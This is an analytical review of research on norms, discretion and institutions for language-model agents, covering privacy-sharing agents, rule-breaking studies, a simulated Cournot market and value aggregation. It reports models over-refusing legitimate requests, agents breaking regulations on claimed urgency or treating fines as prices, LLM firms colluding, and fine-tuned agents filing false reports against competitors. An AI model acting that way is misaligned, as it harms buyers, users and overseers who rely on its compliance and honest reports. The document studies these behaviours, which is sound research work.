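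To test the method, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about sharing their location in eight situations, including a graduation, a hurricane and a visit to a drug rehabilitation centre. They then simulated 580 agents, ten for each student, in three runs of 2,000 steps. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies in a society with mixed attitudes to privacy.

| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
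|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Follow the primary user's preferences | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Choose the most restrictive policy | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Choose the most common preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is measured by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users, with a smaller gap being fairer. Elessar improved the average by only 2 per cent over majority choice, but it halved the loss in the worst cases. In a society where most people cared little about privacy, majority choice had the higher average, 1.387 against 1.383, but Elessar still had the better worst case.

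These results support taking other people's values into account but are weak evidence for letting agents break norms. None of the measures counts violations, so it is unclear how often the agents broke norms or whether breaking them helped. The agents also knew the numerical preferences the simulation used to score them. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and suggest sanctions as one remedy.

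### The dilemma of discretion

An agent that may break a norm for the sake of a value doesn't have to follow bad norms, but it is aligned only if its own values and judgement are sound. Regulating the system was supposed to remove the need to rely on them. Bench-Capon and Modgil's method also requires access to the agents, which a host often lacks, and Montes and Sierra add that such methods require a lot of explicitly coded information.

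Language models have changed this somewhat, because they can reason about a norm's purpose without anyone coding it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives the example of a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. Somebody who walks in wearing brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. People consider both when they judge violations, and the paper reports earlier studies in which language models' judgements correlated very highly with those of people.

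Models often don't act on this ability. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, was applied unfairly, or was valid but had a justified exception. The 18 model configurations tested declined 75.4 per cent of these requests, although they discussed the reason against the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases. They helped least often when a valid rule had a justified exception, as in the park, doing so in 22.7 per cent of those cases.

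Models that were more willing to help break rules were not necessarily better at judging which rules to break. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests that deserved help, but also with 33.5 per cent of the requests where the rule was sound. Pattison and colleagues tested advice to users. Outside the experiment, a model has only the user's word that a rule is unjust, so some refusals may be more reasonable there than in the experiment.

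Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the opposite danger in *Follow the Norm*. They fine-tuned three small models on either everyday rules about fairness and cheating or reversed, self-interested versions of those rules. The models then faced 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that a less qualified person had got a job through favouritism, and human coders classified the models' justifications. Without a steering prompt, the original LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40 per cent of the sampled answers and moral principles in another 40 per cent. After training on the reversed rules, 85 per cent of its justifications appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation.

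The sample works out at only 20 answers per condition, and Qwen shifted much less, with about 70 per cent of its justifications still moral. The direction of the effect is clear enough, though, and prompts had as strong an effect as training. A prompt to be honest and fair brought all the LLaMA versions back to moral principles, while a hostile prompt led the original model to give self-interested justifications in 85 per cent of its answers (17 of 20). A host that relies on an agent's values therefore relies on whoever wrote the agent's latest prompt as well as on its developer.

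*Follow the Norm* is also inconsistent about which action is right. It treats keeping a secret as the safe choice when describing the dilemmas, but as the misaligned choice when discussing the results. This weakens any claim that the models acted badly more than it weakens the finding about justifications. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test harm caused by following a norm, so the study can't show whether removing agents' discretion would be safer.

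### Asking for a justification

A host could let agents break a norm only if they explain why, which would give the host something to check without seeing inside the agent. But many agents already explain themselves when they break rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 language models recommend suppliers for a company. A regulation called for an environmental certificate on large purchases, and suppliers that had one cost nearly twice as much as the others. In 96 per cent of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in work environments, reports that agents weighed the conflict in writing in 75 per cent of the violations examined, compared with 61 per cent of a group of runs in which they stopped.

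A coherent explanation is not a sign of a good reason either. On *Follow the Norm*'s larger test set, 63 per cent of the answers from the LLaMA model trained on reversed rules were wrong but internally consistent, up from 8 per cent before the training. The model described withholding information as setting "clear" boundaries, which makes it sound like good practice.

An urgent deadline was the most effective excuse for breaking the regulation, and one of the easiest to invent. When a user mentioned one for the purchase of a toner cartridge, compliance fell to 9 per cent or less in all 12 of Okamoto and colleagues' models. The regulation was stated as a fact, not a command, and the fine was small and unlikely to be imposed. An agent that lets an ambulance into the park because it's urgent may also let in anyone who claims to be in a hurry.

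Justifications help if somebody questions them. When Okamoto and colleagues merely asked models to double-check their choices, most models that had complied kept their answers, and many that had not complied corrected themselves. GLM 4.7 Flash tended to do the opposite. A host could also publish the purpose of each norm and accept only justifications that appeal to it. The values would then come from the system rather than the agent, but the host would still have to verify the facts.

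### Fines as prices

The host could also set a fine equal to the harm a violation does to others, and let agents decide whether to pay. An ambulance service would pay it to save a patient, while a driver looking for a short cut usually wouldn't. The host doesn't have to judge anyone's reasons, but agents still measure the benefit of a violation by their own values. A delivery firm with a large enough bonus for speed would pay to drive through the park every day, and an agent that gave no weight to the patient's life would stay outside.

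A fine can also weaken a norm that agents would otherwise have followed. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which day-care centres began to fine parents for late pickups. More parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

The procurement test produced a similar effect in some models. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Breaking the rule therefore saved $2,400, so a fine of $2,400 left the violation profitable on average unless an audit was certain. When the rule was a command with no stated penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied in every trial. When the prompt added this fine and said an audit was unlikely, the model's compliance fell to 34 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent with a likely audit and a fine of $7,200. Gemma 4 fell from 100 to 48 per cent, but five of the 12 models stayed at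 100 per cent. These drops are large, but smaller differences mean little because each figure comes from at most 25 trials.

Pricing therefore seems best suited to harms that money can repair, such as a late library book. Even then, the host has to know whether its agents will treat the fine as a reason to comply or as the price of breaking the norm.

### A few norms without exceptions

A host could also allow discretion in general but make a few norms absolute. The argument for this depends partly on how rare real exceptions are. Suppose one in 1,000 vehicles at the park gate is responding to an emergency. An agent at the gate recognises 99 per cent of emergencies and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for emergencies. Of 10,000 vehicles, it correctly admits about 10 and wrongly admits about 200. Only about one admission in 21 is justified, although the agent classifies about 98 per cent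 of vehicles correctly.

This is probably acceptable for the park, since letting in a few unwanted cars does little harm compared with losing a life. It would not be acceptable for a norm against releasing dangerous pathogens, where one mistaken exception could do more harm than all the justified ones prevent. Absolute norms make sense where wrongly breaking the norm is far worse than wrongly following it, and where justified exceptions are rare or hard to recognise.

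A language model may not treat a norm as absolute even if the norm is written that way. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that added context moves most models towards breaking moral rules. More serious rules are not necessarily more resistant to this effect. On the paper's measure, context about consequences shifted judgements by 0.101 for "do not kill" but by only 0.004 for "do not cheat".

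*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models that check behaviour against 57 rules. The models found a given rule violated less often when they saw the whole list than when they saw that rule alone. This is a reason to keep the absolute norms few and to check each one separately, although it doesn't show which verdicts were correct. If even occasional violations are intolerable, the host has to regiment the norm and decide on exceptions itself, for example by giving the ambulance service a key to the bollards.

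## Language-model agents in simulated markets and communities

A host that doesn't regiment a norm can state it in the agents' prompts, or monitor the agents and penalise violations. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in a simulated market where language models ran competing firms. The norm was a ban on collusion, which the firms had a reason to break because colluding is profitable.

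### A Cournot market in numbers

In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The experiment has two firms and two products, A and B. The price of each product is

$$P=100-\tfrac12 Q$$

where Q is the two firms' combined output of it. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Neither can make more than 100 units per round.

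For product A, firm 1 earns most by making 60 − q₂/2 units, where q₂ is firm 2's output. Firm 2 earns most by making 50 − q₁/2. Both conditions hold when firm 1 makes 46.7 units and firm 2 makes 26.7. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. The firms can do better by dividing the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product.

| | Competition | Divided market |
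|---|---|---|
| Total output of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | $63.33 | $70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The firms can reach this outcome without talking to each other, because each sees what the other produced in earlier rounds. While firm 1 makes 60 units of A, firm 2 could still earn an extra $200 in a single round by also making 20 units of A, but it would then risk losing the $356 a round that it gains from the division.

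### A ban in the prompt and a ban with penalties

In the ungoverned condition, each model's prompt contained the recent history of the market and an instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit. In the second condition, called "constitutional", the prompt also contained a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, and a warning that decisions might be monitored, but firms that ignored the ban faced no penalty.

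The third condition, called "institutional", added enforcement based on a governance graph. This is a published list of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them:

- **Active** is normal good standing.
- **Warning** costs nothing but puts the firm under review.
- **Fined** takes 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the firm's profit each round, with a minimum of $200.
- **Suspended** stops the firm from producing for a few rounds.
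- **Credited** is a short period of rehabilitation on the way back from a fine.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can recover by diversifying its output. After two clean rounds in a row, it earns a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level, but it gets no relief while one firm still dominates a product.

One program checks the public output figures for signs of market division. A second applies the penalties and can make only the moves listed in the graph. Every round, each firm receives a notice with both firms' standings and advice on how to recover. The system descends from the electronic institutions of the 2000s, but its participants are language models instead of fish buyers.

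As with the library fine, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Here the gain is $356 a round, and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. That fine is enough to deter the firm if it expects to pay it in more than about 56 per cent of rounds.

### How well each ban worked

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs per condition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

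| | Ungoverned | Ban in the prompt | Ban with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairs. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 1.28 compared with no governance and 1.21 compared with the ban in the prompt. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

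The ban in the prompt made almost no difference on average. It helped somewhat with Grok-4 Fast, whose score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

I would not conclude from this that written bans never work.

The wording instructed firms not to specialise and also to choose whatever output maximised their own profit, and these instructions conflict in this market. In Okamoto and colleagues' procurement test, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a plain command in every trial. The enforced version also gave firms feedback every round, including advice to diversify, and no condition gave this feedback without fines. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the feedback rather than the fines.

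The program also intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so it did not work by deterrence alone. Firms earned only 30 credits, so they made little use of credits to return to good standing.

### A low score and a low price

The collusion score measures how firms divide production, not what buyers pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At these quantities, total output of each product is 85 units and the price is $57.50, lower than under competition. The scoring rules still class this as severe collusion because each firm is so specialised.

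The profits raise the same doubt. Two competing firms would together earn $2,889 a round, and two that divided the market perfectly would earn $3,600. The ungoverned firms together earned $79,829 over a whole run. One of the printed notices dates from round 25, so the runs lasted at least 25 rounds and these firms averaged at most $3,193 a round. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than competing firms would have. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 for them, but this figure appears to compare their profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round, since 79,829/2,889 − 1 = 26.6.

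The experiment is good evidence that penalties changed how the firms divided production, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited. The program fined firms for specialisation and dominance, and the score measured the same two things, so a firm could improve its score without lowering its prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds. Suspending one of two firms can also work against the norm's purpose, because it leaves buyers with a monopolist. A value function based on prices would have avoided most of these problems.

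### Enforcement that agents can misuse

The firms in the Cournot market could influence the program that judged them only through their own output. But in many open systems, a host has to rely on agents to report each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied such systems in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*.

Ye and Steinhardt simulated three settings: marketing agents competing for votes on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing firms sharing a lake. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Half of the agents were "good" and half were "bad". The researchers prompted some of the bad agents to win at all costs and fine-tuned others on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings.

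In the simplest version, any report permanently removed the accused agent. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones and filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot settings, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

At the lake, the same fine-tuned models mostly filed accurate reports. This makes sense because removing a firm that overfishes leaves more fish for everyone else, whereas a marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. In the library and the tax society, the designer sets the probability of detection, but when agents do the reporting, that probability depends on what they gain from a report. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that a designer must expect the enforcement mechanism to become part of the environment in which agents compete.

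They compared four improvements. The first has a small language model check each report before anyone is removed. The second also removes agents whose reports fail the check. The other two give each agent a reputation as a reporter, and check an accusation only when the combined reputation of the accusers is high enough. In the stricter of these, an agent with v confirmed reports and f false ones has the reputation

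$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

where k sets how much false reports count. Everyone starts at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check. With k = 3, an agent with nine confirmed reports and one false one has a reputation of 0.73, so an honest mistake does little damage. An agent with five of each falls to 0.13, and it would take six such agents to trigger a check. Without the growing penalty, and with true and false reports counting equally, that agent would still have a reputation of 0.54.

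The next table shows how well each mechanism removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The last column gives the worst result across all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
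| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | **7.65** | 1.25 |
| Reputation with growing penalties | **2.76** | **2.39** | 4.47 | **1.77** |

Removing false reporters worked best in five of the six cases where prompts suggested or ordered misuse of the reports, because there were many false reports. Among the fine-tuned chatbots it did worse than chance, because good agents also made mistakes and were removed for them. Reputation with growing penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 cases, which makes it the safest choice for a host that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face.

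These scores measure whether the right agents were removed, not whether the others behaved better. The study is therefore better evidence about keeping bad agents out than about steering them. Removal was also permanent. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a sophisticated agent might target the checking model, which they did not test.

### Communities that differ in their values

Both experiments varied the rules, whereas *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents' values. Its simulation, CIVA, has 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o, who work in three factories, exchange messages, and can give each other resources or attack each other. A resident who runs out of resources is removed from the simulation.

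At full efficiency the factories produce 25 units a day, just enough to meet the residents' needs of about one unit each. If the residents spread out evenly, the factories would produce only about 17 units a day, and the residents' initial stocks of about eight units each would last less than four weeks. The residents therefore have to find a better arrangement, or their number will fall.

Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's ten basic values at a time. When all residents lacked benevolence or security, the population soon collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Weakening tradition led to a larger population, while conformity made hardly any difference.

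They also estimated how large a loss the community could survive. Its population tends to return to a stable level, but keeps shrinking if it falls below a lower threshold. The gap between the two was 19.0 residents in the unmodified community and 21.4 without tradition. Without benevolence it was only 5.4, so a few bad days could be fatal. Weakening power reduced the gap to 11.2, so both more and less power than usual did harm.

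Outcomes also depended on the mix of residents. They changed abruptly when about a quarter of the residents lacked benevolence, and when about three quarters placed a strong emphasis on power. A host that tests its rules only on a uniform population could miss such a threshold.

As in the tax society, which values look good depends on the measure. Emphasising tradition raised the equality score from 0.5 to 0.7 and increased cooperation, but it slightly lowered the population, so a designer who scored survival rather than equality would discourage it.

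CIVA has no norm against attacking other residents and no penalties. Zhang and colleagues say their results concern unregulated communities under stress and may not apply to highly institutionalised ones. The agents also got their values from prompts, which bias behaviour only temporarily and may shift several values at once. The study shows that dispositions can determine the outcome where no rules exist, but not whether good rules would have saved the community without benevolence.

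### Writing norms for a shared lake

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, combined the two approaches by letting agents with different starting attitudes make their own norms. The agents fish in a shared lake where the stock regrows between rounds, and they have to infer how their catch affects the future stock. They can see how others are doing and can punish another agent, though doing so also hurts the punisher. After each round, every agent proposes a norm in ordinary language, and the group votes for one. A run ends when the stock collapses, the first agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

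Gupta and colleagues tested seven models with selfish, altruistic and mixed starting attitudes, and ran each combination ten times. When fish regrew quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, and the starting attitudes for only 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 often came close to the 50-round limit. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds, and their norms hardly changed. Some altruistic groups of smaller models failed because they caught too little and starved.

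When fish regrew slowly, the choice of model by itself explained 6 per cent of the variation, and its interaction with the starting attitudes explained another 11 per cent. Larger models survived longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller ones collapsed early whatever their starting attitude.

For three of the models, Gupta and colleagues also removed the vote, the information about how others were doing, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, groups with only the information 17.6, and groups with only the vote 27.1. The average over all four versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for the complete version if each had the same number of runs. An explicit shared norm therefore seems to have produced most of the improvement, and seeing who was getting rich may have reduced it. But the benefit varied by model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups averaged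 16.7 rounds, and groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

### Institutions or models

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually aligned agents can still produce collectively harmful outcomes. Their position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, asks researchers to evaluate each model together with the institution in which it operates. They stress that agents must be able to understand sanctions and recover from them, rather than simply calling for more punishment.

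The Cournot market illustrates their argument. Each model followed its prompt to maximise its firm's profit, so testing one model alone would have found nothing wrong. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the companion to the market experiment, adds that training may fail to instil the intended goals, so a host should make compliance the agent's best option whatever its goals are. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas when no mechanism supports cooperation. Prompting or training can make them more cooperative, it notes, but only if providers and users choose to do it, which is the same problem of access that led researchers to regulate the system.

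Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested the effect of rules by changing a single rule while keeping the agents fixed. In each game, three agents with different amounts of resources must together contribute enough to reach a target. The rule determines who is eliminated if they fall short. Elimination stands for consequences such as shutting an agent down. Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated for four of the models.

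| Who is eliminated | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| A random agent | 16 | 40 | 9 | 21 |
| Whoever the agents vote out | 18 | 76 | 8 | 47 |
| The poorest | 48 | 71 | 15 | 46 |
| The richest | 9 | 37 | 22 | 58 |

Across all seven models, changing the rule moved the figure by 22 to 58 percentage points, which supports the institutional position. But keeping the rule and changing the model moved it by 31 to 68 points. Eliminating the richest was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four other models. The effect of a rule therefore depends heavily on the model. These ranges can't show whether the rule or the model matters more in general, because they depend on which rules and models Chen included.

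Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 situations. For example, if the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the two richer agents could reach it together, but they can also hold back and let the poorest be eliminated. The wording of the rule also mattered for every model. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, a poorest agent was eliminated 81 per cent of the time when the rule named the poorest as the victim, and 22 per cent when the same rule left this out. Over several rounds most of the difference disappeared, because the agents worked out the rule from what happened.

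In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that rules must be supplemented by the agents' own dispositions. Huang and Jin also co-wrote the position paper, so the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument, this one builds on incomplete contracts. Suppose two firms' agents develop software together. A contract can forbid them from contributing nothing, but if nobody can observe effort, it can't require them to work hard. Huang and colleagues prove that in such cases no available rule leads self-interested agents to the best joint outcome.

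The proof assumes that, under each rule, there are situations in which no best outcome is an equilibrium for self-interested agents. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the importance of the result depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails when a contract can cover everything, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

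Their remedy is agents that also care about the total payoff W:

$$V_i=u_i+\lambda W$$

Here uᵢ is the agent's own payoff and λ is the weight it gives to the total. In the untaxed prisoner's dilemma, against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 6 + 12λ and defecting is worth 9 + 9λ, so an agent cooperates if λ exceeds 1. The threshold is the same against a defector. In simulations with language models, Huang and colleagues found that prosocial agents preserved shared resources better than selfish ones under every type of contract they tried. They warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify each other's dispositions.

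In the Cournot market, the same disposition would make things worse for buyers. If W includes only the two firms' profits, a firm with λ above 2 would not sell the other's product even in a single round, because entering that market would cost its competitor more than it gained. The firms' concern for each other would then amount to collusion at the buyers' expense. To prevent this, a designer would have to include the buyers in W, which again means choosing the right values.

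*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes comparing matched populations of agents under different institutions, much as Chen did on a small scale. Chen recommends approving a rule only for a stated context and set of models, and retesting it when either changes. A company that deploys its own agents can do this, but the host of an open market may never learn that a trader has switched models. The host could choose the rule with the best worst case. Among Chen's seven models, that is random elimination, with at most 40 per cent of agents lost, compared with 41 per cent when nobody is eliminated until the end. But the average loss across the models is 19 per cent under random elimination and only 9 per cent when elimination waits until the end.

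## Mask and vaccination rules, and values that people dispute

A rule can stop suiting people as their circumstances and opinions change, just as it can stop suiting a market when traders switch models. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a software agent acts for each person or organisation. Such a system is in "value-norm equilibrium" when its norms and its members' values are aligned, so that members can follow the norms without acting against their values.

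Several of their examples of the opposite come from the pandemic. In one, mandatory vaccination conflicts with the values of people whose religion opposes it. In another, most passengers ignore a strict mask rule. In a third, a vaccination requirement stays in force after the pandemic has ended.

These cases call for different remedies. When the pandemic ends, people may value health as much as before, but the vaccination requirement no longer protects it. Repealing the requirement is enough, and an expiry date would have ended it automatically. The problem with the mask rule is harder to diagnose, because passengers may care little about infection, doubt that masks work, or have noticed that nobody checks. The religious objection is a real conflict of values, and somebody has to decide whose values the rule should serve. Much of this literature tries to resolve such conflicts by combining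 everyone's values into one value system.

### Finding out what people value

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps. An authority identifies the values relevant to a decision, estimates how each person ranks them, and combines the rankings. In the paper's example, policy makers draft COVID-19 rules after an online discussion among citizens, healthcare providers, transit authorities and small businesses.

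Liscio and colleagues prefer to infer values from people's choices and the reasons they give, since answers to questionnaires are often hypothetical and don't match behaviour. Priorities also depend on context, so somebody who usually puts freedom above safety may do the opposite during a pandemic. But choices are ambiguous, and a passenger without a mask may have forgotten it, so people need a chance to correct the estimates of their values.

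Suppose the estimate for a citizen called Amber differs noticeably from the combined result. Her software agent checks whether the list of values is incomplete, the system misread her behaviour, or the method of combining the estimates is at fault. It then helps her reflect on her values and raise the problem with others.

Checking only people like Amber, however, will bias the result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people oppose a mask rule, and the system misreads one person in ten on each side. It counts 260 opponents, of whom 180 are real and 80 are supporters it misread. Checking all 260 removes the 80 mistakes but leaves the count 20 short, because nobody checked the 20 opponents counted as supporters. An authority could avoid this by also checking a random sample of the people counted as supporters.

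### Three answers from the same three people

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, combine value systems by looking for the one that is closest to everybody's. For a single number, such as the weight people give to safety, the problem is

$$\min_x\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-x|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here xᵢ is person i's weight for the value, x is the combined weight, and wᵢ is the person's influence. The designer chooses p, a number of at least 1 that determines how much large disagreements count. Statisticians call this ℓp-regression. Suppose three passengers with equal influence give safety weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

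| p | What the method minimises | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total disagreement | 0.9 (the median) |
| 2 | Squared disagreement | 0.63 (the mean) |
| ∞ | The largest disagreement | 0.5 (the midpoint) |

With p = 1, the result stays at 0.9, because moving it 0.1 towards the third passenger reduces that passenger's disagreement by 0.1 but adds 0.1 for each of the other two. With p = ∞, the result is 0.5, which is 0.4 away from everybody, and any other number would be more than 0.4 away from someone. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian.

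The midpoint depends only on the two most extreme answers, not on anyone's influence. If 99 passengers answered 0.9 and one answered 0.1, the median would still be 0.9 and the mean would rise to 0.892, but the midpoint would remain 0.5. Liscio and colleagues therefore warn that a single false report can significantly affect an egalitarian result. If the lone passenger claimed a weight of 0, the midpoint would fall to 0.45, closer to what that passenger wants, while the mean would fall by only 0.001 and the median wouldn't change.

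Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on survey data about religion and permissiveness from 34 European countries. With p = ∞, religion gets a weight of 0.58, halfway between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94. The other 32 countries don't affect this weight. With p = 1 and countries weighted by population, religion gets a weight of 0.44.

The choice of p can also reverse a norm. Suppose we score permission for adoption by homosexual couples as in the three-country survey case, but with these combined European figures. It gets 0.11 with p = 1 and population weights, which favours permission, and −0.12 with p = ∞, which favours a ban.

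The egalitarian result is not unique, because the rule limits only the largest disagreement, which here concerns how non-religious people judge adoption. By my calculation from the published country figures, the combined religious judgement of divorce could be anything from about −0.22 to 0.28 without increasing that disagreement. The published value is 0.03, but mild disapproval would satisfy the rule equally well.

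The name "egalitarian" is also slightly misleading, because the method protects the person whose *opinion* is furthest from the result, and that may not be the person with the most to lose. One of Ajmeri and colleagues' examples is a lung patient who works with people who don't wear masks. If one of the two people who answered 0.9 is such a patient, the egalitarian method lowers the weight of safety from 0.9 to 0.5 to benefit somebody who dislikes masks.

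Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, recommend p = ∞ for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, where a minority has much at stake. This works if the people with much at stake also hold the unusual opinions, which is plausible for ramps but not for masks. For city budgets on which few poorer residents vote, they suggest a p between 1 and ∞. But a higher p helps anyone whose opinion is far from the majority's, rich or poor. Giving more influence wᵢ to the groups that vote least would be more direct.

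*A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) describes a way to balance several of these ethical principles. Someone still has to choose which principles to include and what counts as balanced.

### The order of combining

With several people and several values, the designer has to combine scores both across people and across values, and Sierra and colleagues point out that the order can change the result. Suppose two passengers score a mask rule from 0 to 1 on safety and freedom. The first thinks the rule protects everybody but takes away their freedom, and gives it 1 for safety and 0 for freedom. The second thinks masks are useless but not much of an imposition, and gives it 0 for safety and 1 for freedom. The designer averages across people but takes the lower score across values, as in one of the tax compromises. The rule scores 0.5 if the designer averages first, and 0 if the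 designer takes the lower scores first.

If the designer first takes each person's lowest score and then averages across people, both lowest scores are 0, so the rule scores 0. If the designer first averages the scores for each value and then takes the lower average, safety and freedom both average 0.5, so the rule scores 0.5. The result depends only on the order of the steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging at both steps would give 0.5 in either order.

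Under the second order, the rule is moderately successful on both values, which neither passenger believes. The first order reflects each passenger's view that the rule fails completely on some value. But it can be too strict in a large society, because a rule's successes count for nothing if everyone finds some value on which it scores 0.

### One word for opposite values

People may also mean different things by the same word. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence. Suppose two people both rank security first, but one rates a gun ban at 1 and the other at −1. The averaged value system ranks security first and rates the ban at 0, so it represents neither of them.

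Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, here into public and personal security, and letting people rank the two separately. Splitting a value makes the disagreement visible but doesn't resolve it. The same approach could work for masks, where "freedom" can mean freedom from a mandate or a lung patient's freedom to take the train.

### Several agreements instead of one

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows several agreements instead of seeking a single one. Each person has a value system and a limit on how far an agreement may depart from it. Agents link to others whose values are close enough, then repeatedly move their values towards their neighbours' while being pulled back towards their own starting point. They drop links to agents that are too far away. Each group that remains connected ends up with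 its own agreement.

The method treats people as less flexible about the values they care about most. Lowering a value's weight from 0.6 to 0.5 counts as four times as great a loss to a person as lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy. They set the limit at four levels, based on how far apart the participants' value systems were.

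| Limit on disagreement | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 |
| Median | 8 |
| Upper quartile | 3 |
| Largest distance | 1 |

With eight groups, the policy of becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first in one group and last in another, a difference that a single agreement would have hidden.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were substantially better represented in smaller groups than under a single consensus. This is not very surprising, because they measure representation by closeness to a person's own values, and a smaller group's values tend to be closer to each member's. If everybody formed a group of one, the score would be perfect but there would be no agreement. The limits came from the researchers' formula, so the study doesn't show how far the participants were willing to concede.

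Several agreements are useful where several policies can coexist. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different areas if the groups live apart. Similarly, a railway could make masks compulsory in some carriages, but an infection that spreads through a whole city requires one rule.

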